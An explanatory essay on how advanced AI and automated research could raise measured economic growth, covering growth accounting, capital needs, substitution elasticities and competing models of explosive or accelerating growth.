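# How advanced AI could raise measured economic growth, and how much capital the transition would need

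## What are real growth, productivity and capital?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for a century and a half, and most rich countries today grow at that pace or somewhat slower. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of the cognitive work employers now pay people to do, at a competitive cost. Some economists and AI developers expect it to raise the growth rate several times over, while others expect a gain no larger than the one computers brought. Both groups use the terms of growth economics, which are few and mostly concern careful accounting.

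### Output and prices

*Gross domestic product (GDP)*, a glossary entry from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, defines GDP as the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Statisticians count only final products to avoid double counting, so they include a loaf of bread but do not add the flour that went into it. GDP also equals household consumption plus investment, government spending on goods and services, and exports minus imports. Building a factory counts as investment, so it adds to GDP before the factory has made anything.

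Nominal GDP values output at current prices and real GDP values it at constant prices, so real GDP rises only when the quantity of goods and services does, as Mankiw explains in a standard textbook. If a bakery sold 100 loaves at $2.00 last year and 103 at $2.10 this year, its nominal output grew by about 8 percent and its real output by 3 percent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts the American economy's annualized growth that quarter at 6.2 percent in current dollars and 4.3 percent in real terms, and higher prices account for the difference. A single quarter is a poor guide to the trend, though. Real growth was 2.2 percent the quarter before, and the agency's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 percent.

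Statisticians convert nominal output to real output by dividing spending by a price index, a measure of average price change. It is hard to build an index that accounts well for new or improved products.

Real GDP per person is real GDP divided by the population. It is a better rough guide to living standards than total real GDP, which a country can raise just by adding people.

### The capital stock

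An economy's capital stock is the buildings, machines, software and other lasting assets it uses in production. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) sorts American business capital into 90 types, including inventories, land, software and the results of research and development. In 2024, capital input in private business outside farming grew by 2.7 percent, and software, research and other intellectual property accounted for 1.6 percentage points of that growth.

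Capital wears out or goes out of date, and economists call the yearly loss depreciation. Gross investment is all spending on new capital in a year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis measures it without subtracting depreciation, so it includes a truck that only replaces an old one. Net investment is gross investment minus depreciation, and the McGraw Hill textbook glossary equates it with the increase in the capital stock.

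The capital-output ratio is the capital stock divided by a year's output. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with a capital stock of 300, which gives a ratio of three. If 5 percent of the stock wears out each year, the economy has to invest 15 a year to keep the stock constant. If it invests 21, the stock grows by 6, or 2 percent.

### Productivity and growth accounting

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It can rise because workers have more equipment, or because the same workers with the same equipment get more done. To separate the two, economists use a production function, a formula that links output to inputs. The usual one is

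Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

where Y is real output, K the capital stock, L the amount of labour, and a the weight on capital, commonly about one third. A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. In words, output equals productivity times a weighted blend of machines and people. If an economy doubles both K and L, output doubles. If it doubles K alone, output rises by only 26 percent, and the next 26 percent takes twice as much new capital as the last. These are the diminishing returns that normally stop a country from growing for ever by piling up machines.

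For small changes the formula turns into a sum:

growth of Y ≈ growth of A + a × growth of K + (1 − a) × growth of L

Suppose an economy grows at 2 percent a year, with capital also growing at 2 percent and hours of work at 0.5 percent. Capital contributes a third of 2, or 0.67 percentage points, and labour contributes two thirds of 0.5, or 0.33 points. Together they account for 1.0 point of growth, and the remaining 1.0 is counted as growth in total factor productivity.

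Statisticians can't observe A directly, so they calculate it as a remainder. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes it as the joint effect of new technology, better organisation, economies of scale, shifts of resources between uses and other factors. It also includes any errors in measuring output or inputs. The agency estimates that in 2025 output in the private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.6 percent, capital input by 2.7 percent and labour input by 1.1 percent. Combined, the two inputs grew by 1.7 percent, which left growth of 0.8 percent in total factor productivity (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding).

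In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones breaks down growth in output per person over a longer period. Of the 2 percent a year that the United States has averaged since the 1950s, he attributes 1.3 points to total factor productivity, 0.5 to better-educated workers, 0.2 to a larger share of the population in work, and none to capital. Capital's contribution is zero, even though Americans have built a great deal of it since 1950, because Jones uses the ratio of capital to output instead of the capital stock, and that ratio has barely changed. Capital that accumulates only because output has grown is not counted separately. By this method, the 1.0 percent productivity growth in the invented economy above would account for the whole 1.5 percent rise in output per hour. On this reading, investment has mostly followed growth, and a large part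 of the argument about AI is over whether that would still hold once machines could stand in for workers.

### How easily one input replaces another

A taxi firm with ten drivers and ten cars gains very little from an eleventh car, beyond a spare in case one breaks down. If the cars can drive themselves, the firm can carry more passengers with each extra car, however many drivers it has. The elasticity of substitution measures this difference as the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent. It is close to zero for ordinary cars and drivers and very high for self-driving cars and drivers.

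When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, the scarce input limits total output. The production function above, called Cobb-Douglas, has an elasticity of exactly one. The table uses a more general formula, which lets the elasticity vary, to show how output changes when capital multiplies and labour stays the same. Output starts at 1, and the two inputs have equal weight.

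| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the capital | Output with 1,000 times the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | about 500 |

With an elasticity of one half, no amount of capital can more than double output. For the real economy, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, put the present elasticity between capital and labour at one or less. Their central question is whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour "to drive growth on its own". The same reasoning applies to tasks within a job or an industry. When tasks substitute poorly for one another, a single slow or costly task, called a bottleneck task, can limit output however cheap the others become.

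### Growth-rate arithmetic

Growth compounds, so even low annual rates produce large increases over time. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas advise people to decide first how much richer they expect the world to be at some date, and then work out the growth rate. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) calculates that an economy that doubles in 15 years has grown by 4.7 percent a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time has grown by 16.6 percent a year. The annual rate is the fifteenth root of the multiple, minus one. For modest rates, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time in years.

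| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same total. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year for the first five of its 15 years must then grow by 6.1 percent a year to double by the end, or by almost 25 percent a year to grow tenfold.

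It also matters whether a forecast is about the level of output or its growth rate. Suppose a new tool makes the economy 10 percent more productive over five years and then has no further effect. Growth is about two percentage points higher for those five years and then returns to its old rate, while output stays 10 percent higher than it would have been.

Most published estimates of AI's effect are of this kind. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* collects several. The bank Goldman Sachs estimates that AI would raise world GDP by 7 percent after ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, and Aldasoro and colleagues estimate a gain of 20 to 45 percent for the United States over the same period. These studies assume that AI replaces only part of human labour, but advanced AI would replace more. The same chapter also cites a 2001 model by the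 economist Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human task and output grows by 45 percent a year. After a decade at that rate, an economy would be about 41 times its original size, whereas the top of Aldasoro and colleagues' range would leave it 45 percent larger than it would otherwise have been.

### Two meanings of "explosive"

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as gross world product, the GDP of the whole world, growing by more than 30 percent a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a stricter definition that requires a year's world output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes quick recoveries from disasters.

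Other economists use "explosive" differently. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, apply it to "superexponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. A plainer name for this is accelerating growth. An economy that grew by a steady 35 percent a year would be explosive by the 30 percent test, but its growth would not be accelerating. Growth in world output per person has accelerated over the past five centuries while staying far below 30 percent. According to DeLong's *The Reality of Economic Growth*, it was perhaps 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1800, about 1 percent in the nineteenth century and about 2 percent in the twentieth.

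The two can also happen together. In an example from Trammell and Korinek, robots build more robots while the technology for building them improves, so their number doubles in one year and triples in the next.

### Historical yardsticks

American GDP per person rose nearly 17-fold, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, according to Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth*. Growth was above 2 percent a year in some decades and below it in others, but it kept returning to that rate. Jones points out that electricity, the internal combustion engine and semiconductors all arrived during those years without raising the trend. He suggests that growth may have stayed at 2 percent because a big new technology arrived every few decades, in which case AI might only keep it there a while longer.

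Shorter booms have happened. The University of Chicago economist Syverson (2026) estimates that American labour productivity grew nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, about 1.5 percent in the 2010s and about 2.2 percent since mid-2022. He doubts that AI alone started the latest pickup, which began when AI investment was still small. He finds that earlier technologies used across the whole economy added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two.

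The fastest sustained growth in any large economy came in East Asia. Total output grew by roughly 9 to 10 percent a year in Japan from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and in China for about three decades from 1980. Both countries started far behind and could adopt machines and methods that richer countries had already developed. Countries at the technological frontier have no one more advanced to copy, and none has sustained growth close to those rates.

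### What is in dispute

Economists disagree about how fast AI could make output grow. In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce a singularity, a point at which modelled output heads to infinity, within six years. Moll and Imas think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They accept that standard growth theory permits an explosion, but doubt that the necessary conditions, such as fast automation across the whole economy and continued high spending on whatever gets automated, will all hold at once. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers acceleration distinctly possible but expects it to be delayed until machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that now hold output back.

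A better design for a drug or a reactor yields no output until someone has paid for and built a plant. To grow faster, an economy may have to invest a larger share of its output. Some of that investment is hard to see. Firms that adopt AI also have to retrain workers and redesign how they operate, as Syverson notes, and this uses real resources just as construction does.

Measured growth can also differ from real growth. National accounts mostly treat the cost of reorganising a firm as an expense rather than an investment. Syverson argues that they therefore understate productivity growth while a new technology spreads, then overstate it later, when the reorganised firms produce more with an asset that statisticians never counted as an input. Studying earlier technologies with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, he found that the understatement could last well beyond a decade.

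## Why could machines that do human work make output grow faster?

An economy with a fixed number of workers and no new technology eventually stops growing, even if it keeps investing. Suppose its capital is worth 3.5 times its annual output, 5 percent of that capital wears out each year, and it invests 25 percent of its output. At first the capital stock grows by about 2 percent a year. But diminishing returns slow the growth of output, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines keeps rising with the stock. Growth stops once capital reaches five times annual output, because replacement then takes the whole 25 percent. If capital has its usual weight of one third in production, output has by then risen by about 20 percent.

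Better technology has kept rich countries growing, but even computers have not removed the limit so far. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman gives the example of clerks who once did arithmetic for a living. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic, but output hasn't grown anywhere near a billionfold, because the other work that has to go with the arithmetic has not grown as much.

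### Workers that an economy can build

The limit disappears if machines can do everything workers do. Labour then becomes something an economy can get more of by investing, as it does with lorries or buildings. Trammell and Korinek start from the simplest case, in which people and machines are perfect substitutes:

Y = qK + bL

Here K is the capital stock, now including the computers and robots that do people's jobs, and q is the output each unit of capital produces in a year. L is the number of human workers, and b is the output of each. The growth rate follows in three steps.

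1. The human contribution, bL, stays the same while qK grows. After a while people account for a negligible part of the total, so Y is roughly qK. Doubling the machines doubles output.
2. The capital stock grows by whatever the economy invests, minus what wears out. If it invests a share s of output and a share d of capital wears out each year, the yearly increase is sY − dK, or sqK − dK.
3. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, sq − d. Output is proportional to capital, so it grows at the same rate.

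Since q is one divided by the capital-output ratio, the result is:

growth = (share of output invested ÷ capital-output ratio) − depreciation rate

With a capital-to-output ratio of 3.5, each dollar of capital yields about 29 cents of output a year. An economy that invests 25 percent of its output adds 7.1 percent to its capital stock each year and loses 5 percent of the stock to wear, so it grows by 2.1 percent. If it invested all of its output, it would grow by 23.6 percent.

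The 2.1 percent is no faster than capital grew at the start of the earlier example, when people still ran the machines. Replacing the people keeps growth from fading and lets output rise as fast as capital instead of a third as fast, but it does not make growth explosive. Even if people invested all output and consumed nothing, growth would fall short of 30 percent a year, so explosive growth needs both high investment and more output from each unit of capital.

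| Capital-output ratio | Growth if 25% of output is invested | If 50% is invested | If 100% is invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 20% | 45% |
| 1 | 20% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 31% | 66% | 138% |

Weaker assumptions than perfect substitution give much the same result. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates essential work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from work that need not expand. Producing energy and delivering goods are essential in this sense, while arts and crafts or hospitality are not. Once computers can do all the essential work, output grows as fast as the economy's computing power, even if people still do some of the other work.

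The machines also don't have to be cheap at first. Trammell and Korinek note that if wages keep rising and the cost of a robot stays the same, building robots eventually becomes profitable. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models firms that can automate more tasks as they accumulate data and capital. In this model, production at any given moment may still require both capital and labour, but capital eventually does nearly all of it.

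Advanced AI does cognitive work, so the full mechanism also requires robots to do the physical work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) leaves rapid progress in robotics out of its projections to 2030. Growth still reaches 15 percent a year in its extreme scenario, in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. But that growth comes from automation spreading through existing jobs, not from machines multiplying.

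### What a machine worker might cost

Today's capital-to-output ratio of 3.5 comes from an economy in which the supply of workers limits how much capital can produce. *Explosive growth from AI automation* uses American figures for 2019, when about 180 million workers used $70 trillion of capital to produce $20 trillion of output. That is roughly $390,000 of capital per worker. If a machine worker costs far less than that, an economy can add many more workers to its existing capital and raise total output a great deal for a modest outlay.

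The review estimates the cost of a machine worker from the price of computer hardware. It assumes that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and chips with that capacity cost around $15,000 at 2023 prices. It then uses a conventional production function with a weight of 0.7 on labour, human or machine, and assumes that the economy can buy machine workers at that price, with no technical progress. If the economy divides its investment optimally between machine workers and other capital, the capital-output ratio falls to about 0.66. Investing 20 percent of output, which is ordinary for a rich country, then gives growth of 30 percent a year before depreciation.

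The conclusion depends heavily on the price:

- **Wear.** The 30 percent figure treats depreciation as negligible, although the cost estimate has the chips running for three years. If 30 percent of all capital wore out each year, the economy would have to invest 40 percent of its output.
- **The brain estimate.** A brain might perform ten times as many operations. A machine worker would then cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow by 30 percent.
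- **Bodies.** The $15,000 buys only the computing. The review mentions industrial spot-welding robots at around $100,000 each. If every machine worker needed one, the required investment share would be about 83 percent.
- **Delay.** If investment took a little over three years on average to become working capital, growth of 30 percent would fall to less than 19 percent.

Falling prices have the opposite effect. The review estimates that hardware costs halve about every two and a half years, and better software would also lower the cost of a machine worker. The review calls the calculation a toy model, which seems right. The calculation is useful because it shows that the most important number is the cost of a machine that can replace a worker, including a robot body if the job needs one.

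Little of this is visible in economic data yet. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of a shift to growth driven by machines, and found no decisive evidence in July 2026. Six indicators were neutral, including output growth and productivity growth. Two indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, gave strong evidence, but both have been rising for a long time. A more direct test is how much of the price of electronics goes to capital across the whole supply chain. That share would approach 100 percent if machines were making machines without people, but it is flat or slightly falling. The lab doesn't use the capital-output ratio as an indicator, because the ratio could rise while firms build up equipment and fall only later, once automation is extensive enough to raise output.

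### Ideas and increasing returns

A second factory with the same machines and the same number of workers should make as much as the first, so an economy that doubles its workers and machines should double its output. The second factory doesn't need a new design, because any number of workers can use an idea at the same time. If the economy also improves its designs as it doubles its workers and machines, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

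In the growth formula, increasing returns lower the capital-output ratio as capital grows. Suppose each doubling of capital, together with the ideas that come with it, multiplies output by 2.3 instead of 2. An economy that starts with a ratio of 3.5 and invests 25 percent of its output takes about 26 years to double its capital stock the first time. The fifth doubling takes about eight years, and by the end of it capital is growing by 9.3 percent a year. Growth accelerates without limit in this example, but the first five doublings take about 77 years in total.

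*Explosive growth from AI automation* argues that this kind of loop has operated before. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth sped up over the centuries. In the twentieth century, population growth slowed in richer countries, so extra output no longer led to as many new thinkers, and growth stopped accelerating. Machine workers would restore the loop because output could again be turned into workers, much faster than people can raise children. The review accepts that culture and institutions also shaped this history, and that the figures for the distant past are open to question.

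New ideas also get harder to find as technology advances, which weakens the loop. The review works out how much weakening it can stand. Let r be the growth in technology that comes from each 1 percent of sustained growth in research effort, and let d measure returns to scale in the inputs that an economy can build. If d is one, doubling those inputs doubles output. Growth accelerates whenever

r + d > 1

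Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that r is about 0.32 for the American economy, so d has to exceed 0.68. Growth would then accelerate even if doubling all the machines and machine workers raised output by only a little more than 60 percent. The copying argument suggests a d close to one, well above this threshold. But the estimate of r comes from an economy with human researchers, and r could be higher or lower once machines do the research. The condition also doesn't determine how soon the acceleration would become noticeable.

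### One-off gains, steady rates and acceleration

Models of advanced AI give very different results mainly because they rest on different assumptions about whether machines can do all of production, whether technology keeps improving, and whether some input is fixed. The 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's review sorts these possibilities within one framework.

| What machines can do | Technology | Fixed inputs such as land | Long-run effect on output |
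|---|---|---|---|
| All production | Does not improve | Needed, but replaceable to a degree | One-off gain |
| All production | Does not improve | Unimportant | Higher steady growth rate |
| All production | Improves at a steady rate | Needed, but replaceable to a degree | Higher steady growth rate |
| All production | Improves at a steady rate | Unimportant | Accelerating growth |
| All production and research | Improves faster as research expands | Unimportant, or a small share of costs | Usually accelerating growth, heading to infinity at a finite date |

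No economy would reach the infinity in the last row. It appears because the equations leave out some limit that would slow growth first. If machines could do research but not production, the result would depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how well researchers can work in parallel.

The labels in the last column do not show how fast output grows over the next few decades. When machines do all production and technology improves by 1 percent a year, output per unit of capital also rises by 1 percent a year. Growth accelerates, but with a starting capital-to-output ratio of 3.5 and investment of 25 percent of output, capital growth takes 70 years to rise from 2.1 to 9.3 percent a year. A one-off gain can produce faster growth for a time. If automation raised output tenfold over eight years and then had no further effect, growth would average 33 percent a year during those eight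 years.

Economists who agree that machines will do all the important work can still disagree about whether growth would accelerate. Restrepo finds that AI in science would sustain growth even with a shrinking population, but would not produce a singularity. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation usually would. Much of the difference arises because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas in Trammell and Korinek's models a richer economy buys more machines, which make it richer still. Their assumption seems closer to how firms behave, at least while chip factories and power stations can expand to meet demand.

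### Land, minerals and time

The Earth has a fixed amount of land and minerals. If output could grow only in proportion to the land and minerals used, it would stop growing when they ran out, however many machine workers there were.

Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources matter too little at present to stop growth soon. Resources account for less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not noticeably rising. Sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as the world uses. The rare-earth metals used in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the crust, so an economy with enough energy can keep mining and refining them.

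Even a small fixed input slows growth, by an amount that depends on its share of income. In the model, the long-run growth rate equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs the economy can't accumulate. Today the main such input is labour, which receives about two thirds of income, so technical progress of 1 percent a year supports growth of 1.5 percent a year in output per person. If machines replaced workers and only natural resources stayed fixed, with 5 percent of income, the same progress would support growth of 20 percent a year. Even without technical progress, such an economy would expand almost 900-fold before growth stopped, though over many centuries, if it began with a capital-output ratio of 3.5 and invested 25 percent of output.

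*Explosive growth from AI automation* estimates how much physical room is left for growth. The planet has about 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, roughly 67 times the 1.5 million that buildings and roads cover, and energy use could rise by an even larger factor. The review concludes that output could grow about a hundredfold with no improvement in efficiency, enough for 17 or 18 years of growth at 30 percent a year. It judges it unlikely (a probability of 10 to 33 percent) that fixed or slow-growing inputs would prevent explosive growth.

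These replies are convincing about the total quantity of resources but less so about how fast an economy could start using them. The 5 percent share reflects the fact that firms have had decades to adapt to scarcity. Trammell and Korinek cite research showing that other inputs replace energy poorly over short periods and much better over long ones. An economy that doubled every two or three years would be limited to short-run substitution, so resources could take a much larger share of income than they do now and hold growth back further.

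Growth may also be limited by processes that extra workers can't speed up, such as growing crystals or cooling metals. Shulman has looked for a process like this that would prevent fast growth and has not found a good candidate, since firms can run many experiments in parallel or switch to materials they can make sooner. He also notes that human reproduction is such a process, because it caps population growth at around 4 percent a year. That cap made no difference when technology took a thousand years to double, but it became a serious constraint once technology took twenty. Other delays that go unnoticed at 2 percent growth could similarly matter at 30 percent.

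## How much could AI speed up research, and would that speed up growth?

A rich country whose workers are already well equipped keeps growing mainly by finding better technology, which takes research. AI that could do research might therefore raise growth for longer than AI that only took over existing jobs. How much it would raise growth depends on how much new technology an extra researcher, human or machine, can add.

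### How research turns into technology

Economists describe this relationship with an idea production function, which comes from work by Paul Romer and Charles Jones in the 1990s. Korinek and colleagues write it as

new ideas in a year = ν × R^λ × A^φ

Here R is research input, meaning the people and equipment at work on research. A is the stock of ideas found so far, valued by how productive those ideas make the economy. The constant ν only sets the scale. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

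growth of A = ν × R^λ × A^(φ−1)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research goes when more people work on it at once. If λ is one, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a year. If λ is one half, perhaps because teams often duplicate each other's work, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. Past discoveries can make new ones easier, as the microscope did for biologists, which raises φ. But researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first, which lowers it. If φ were one, a constant number of researchers would keep technology growing at a constant rate. With φ below one, the same number of researchers produces slower and slower growth.

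Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues tested which case holds in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimated research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, then compared it with the progress that followed. In their best-known case, computer chips, the density of transistors kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found that research productivity also fell in farming and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, the growth from a given research effort has halved about every 13 years.

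If λ is one, they estimate that 1 − φ is 3.1 for the whole economy. Each time technology doubles, research effort must then be about 8.6 times as large (2 to the power 3.1) to keep technology growing at the same rate. Dividing 1 by 3.1 gives the r of 0.32 in the previous section. This value of r could be too low if the statistics miss some of what research achieves, such as better products.

The estimate implies that a one-off increase in research effort boosts productivity growth only temporarily. Suppose productivity is growing by 1 percent a year, supported by research effort that grows by 3.1 percent a year. Research effort then doubles at once and afterwards grows at its old rate.

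| Years after research effort doubles | Productivity growth | Productivity compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | the same |
| 5 | 1.7% | 4% higher |
| 20 | 1.4% | 13% higher |
| Long run | 1.0% | 25% higher |

To hold productivity growth at 5 percent a year, research effort would have to grow by about 15.5 percent a year, doubling in less than five years. No country could train scientists at that rate for long. AI developers could plausibly add machine researchers that fast, since their number depends on how many chips the developers have and how efficiently their software runs.

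### Feedback between fields of research

A single estimate for the whole economy hides large differences between fields. According to Bloom and his co-authors, chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort on chips grew by about 7 percent. Each 1 percent increase in research effort therefore yielded an increase in density of about 5 percent, roughly 15 times the return for the whole economy. Ideas were getting harder to find in chip research too, but this mattered much less because progress was so fast.

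Davidson and colleagues build their model around such differences. It divides research into sectors, and progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better AI software makes better machine researchers. They improve both the software and the chips it runs on, and better chips can run more machine researchers. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and a richer economy spends more on research and computing. Growth accelerates if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

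A simplified version with three research sectors makes the condition easier to see. AI labour is the total work that AI can do. It grows when software or chips improve, and when the economy spends more on chips. The example assumes that AI does 10 percent of the tasks in all research and all production, and that tasks combine as in the Cobb-Douglas formula, with an elasticity of substitution of one. Then 1 percent more AI labour raises research effort by 0.1 percent. The table shows how that increase passes through the feedback loops. The return for hardware research comes from the chip figures above, the return for software research is an assumed round number, and research outside computing has the economy-wide return of 0.32.

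| What improves | Gain per 1% more research effort | What 1% more AI labour adds back to AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | 1% | 0.10% |
| Computer hardware | 5% | 0.50% |
| Output, which pays for more chips | 0.32% in technology outside computing | 0.15% |
| Total | | 0.75% |

In the output row, 0.10 of the 0.15 comes from AI's own work in production. The other 0.05 comes from better technology outside computing and the investment that follows from it.

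At 10 percent automation, every 1 percent of extra AI labour leads to only 0.75 percent more, so each round is smaller than the last and the process dies down. That figure rises to 1 percent when AI does about 13 percent of tasks. Beyond that point, each round is larger than the last and growth accelerates. This threshold applies to the small version, with its assumed return for software, and refers to the share of tasks that AI does in every sector at once. AI companies could automate far more than 13 percent of their own research without the wider economy coming near the threshold.

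The threshold is low partly because hardware research has had such a high return. If that return were 1 instead of 5, the threshold in the small version would be 29 percent. Chip designers have been approaching physical limits for years, so the high return may not last.

The threshold also depends on tasks having an elasticity of substitution of one. If tasks substitute less easily, the work left to people increasingly holds back the rest, and automating a fixed share of tasks can't sustain acceleration. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite these bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, so acceleration would then depend on the pace of automation rather than on a fixed threshold.

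### Why the simulation reaches a singularity in six years

The six-year singularity mentioned at the start comes from a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to recent trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors.

In the small version, with software research fully automated, 1 percent more AI labour yields 1 percent better software. This return of 1 is exactly enough to sustain the process without speeding it up. Five percent automation elsewhere adds 0.25 through hardware and 0.07 through output, for a total of 1.32. If the return to software research were only 0.7, software alone would fall short, but the total would be just above 1, so acceleration would still be possible.

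Growth accelerates if the total is above one, but the date of the singularity depends on how far above one the total is. One example is a single loop in which software improves the machine researchers who write it, with software quality doubling once a year when the loop starts.

| Strength of the loop | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until the equations reach infinity |
|---|---|---|
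| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 16 years |
| 1.32 | 15% shorter | 6 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3 years |

At a strength of 1.32, the first doubling takes 11 months and an endless series of ever shorter doublings fits into six years. This matches the paper's six years partly by luck, because the full model has more sectors and its own starting values. Current data can't reliably distinguish a strength of 1.1 from one of 1.3, and that difference alone moves the end of the series by a decade. The simulation also assumes that software research is automated, and doesn't predict when, or whether, AI companies will achieve this.

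### Why a second model finds almost no effect

In the extreme scenario modeled by Korinek and colleagues, faster research leaves the stock of ideas just 0.6 percent higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI. This is very different from the other paper's result, but Anton Korinek is an author of both, so the gap comes more from what each model includes than from a dispute over facts.

In the scenarios, research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, starting at 3.5 percent in 2024 and rising slowly. AI therefore adds to research only by making the economy larger. By 2030, research input in the extreme scenario is about 32 percent higher than it would be without AI.

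The long-run response of ideas to research is 1/2.86, or about 0.35. The 2.86 is Bloom and his co-authors' 3.1 in other units. Korinek and colleagues multiply 3.1 by 0.6, labour's share of income, because they value ideas by what they do for workers' productivity. They then add 1 because they measure research input in goods instead of researchers, and a given amount of goods pays for fewer researchers as wages rise. The long-run gain is

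0.28 × 0.35 ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percent. Very little of it arrives by 2030. Without AI, the stock of ideas grows by 1.67 percent a year in this model. Research input that is 32 percent higher raises the rate to about 2.2 percent, so a whole year at the 2030 level of research would add only half a percent. Most of the extra research also comes in the last two or three years. The effect on total factor productivity is smaller still, about 0.4 percent, because these ideas raise the productivity of labour alone.

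| | Davidson and colleagues | Korinek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How AI adds to research | It does research tasks itself | It raises GDP, and research gets a share |
| Stock of ideas | Several sectors that help one another | One for the whole economy |
| Does research improve AI? | Yes | No, each scenario sets AI's progress in advance |
| Can growth run away? | Yes, if the loops are strong enough | No |

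The third row matters most. Korinek and colleagues say the cost savings they assume for each scenario in effect already include any gains from AI improving itself. The 0.6 percent therefore covers only the extra technology that would come from a richer economy spending more on research, not faster AI progress. They call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound".

The low figure illustrates how slowly a moderate increase in research raises productivity. A much larger increase would have a noticeable effect sooner. If AI made all research effort in the economy ten times as large overnight, Bloom and his co-authors' estimate would imply productivity about 31 percent higher after five years. The effect on growth depends most on whether effective research grows by a third or by a factor of ten or more, and economists can't settle that with past data on human researchers.

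### How many researchers can work at once

In both models, more research always speeds up progress, even if each addition helps less. If λ is one half, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make progress a thousand times as fast. The formula sets no upper limit on this speed, but Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks it should. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with production. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that make the same discovery have produced hardly more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and then combine the results.

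Trammell's example is a factory that builds robots and wants to build them faster. However many engineers join the project, productivity won't have doubled ten minutes later. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone must develop it first. He calls such tools parallelization technology and adds them to the idea production function as a limit:

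effective research = the smaller of research input and what parallelization technology can put to use

He thinks the limit has seldom mattered for human research, because there were fewer researchers than ways to use them. Automation could make the limit matter by multiplying the number of researchers very quickly. The effect would then depend on how fast the limit rises.

- If it rises at least as fast as research input, the usual models hold and their conclusions stand.
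- If it rises more slowly than research input but still faster than the technology itself, growth accelerates, but more slowly than those models imply.
- If it rises only fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate.

This weakens a common argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve one another ever faster. Its supporters note that the quality of AI algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it, which implies a loop strength above one. Trammell accepts that a strength below one would rule out an explosion if other inputs stayed fixed, but he argues that a strength above one would not guarantee an explosion if the limit on parallel work applies.

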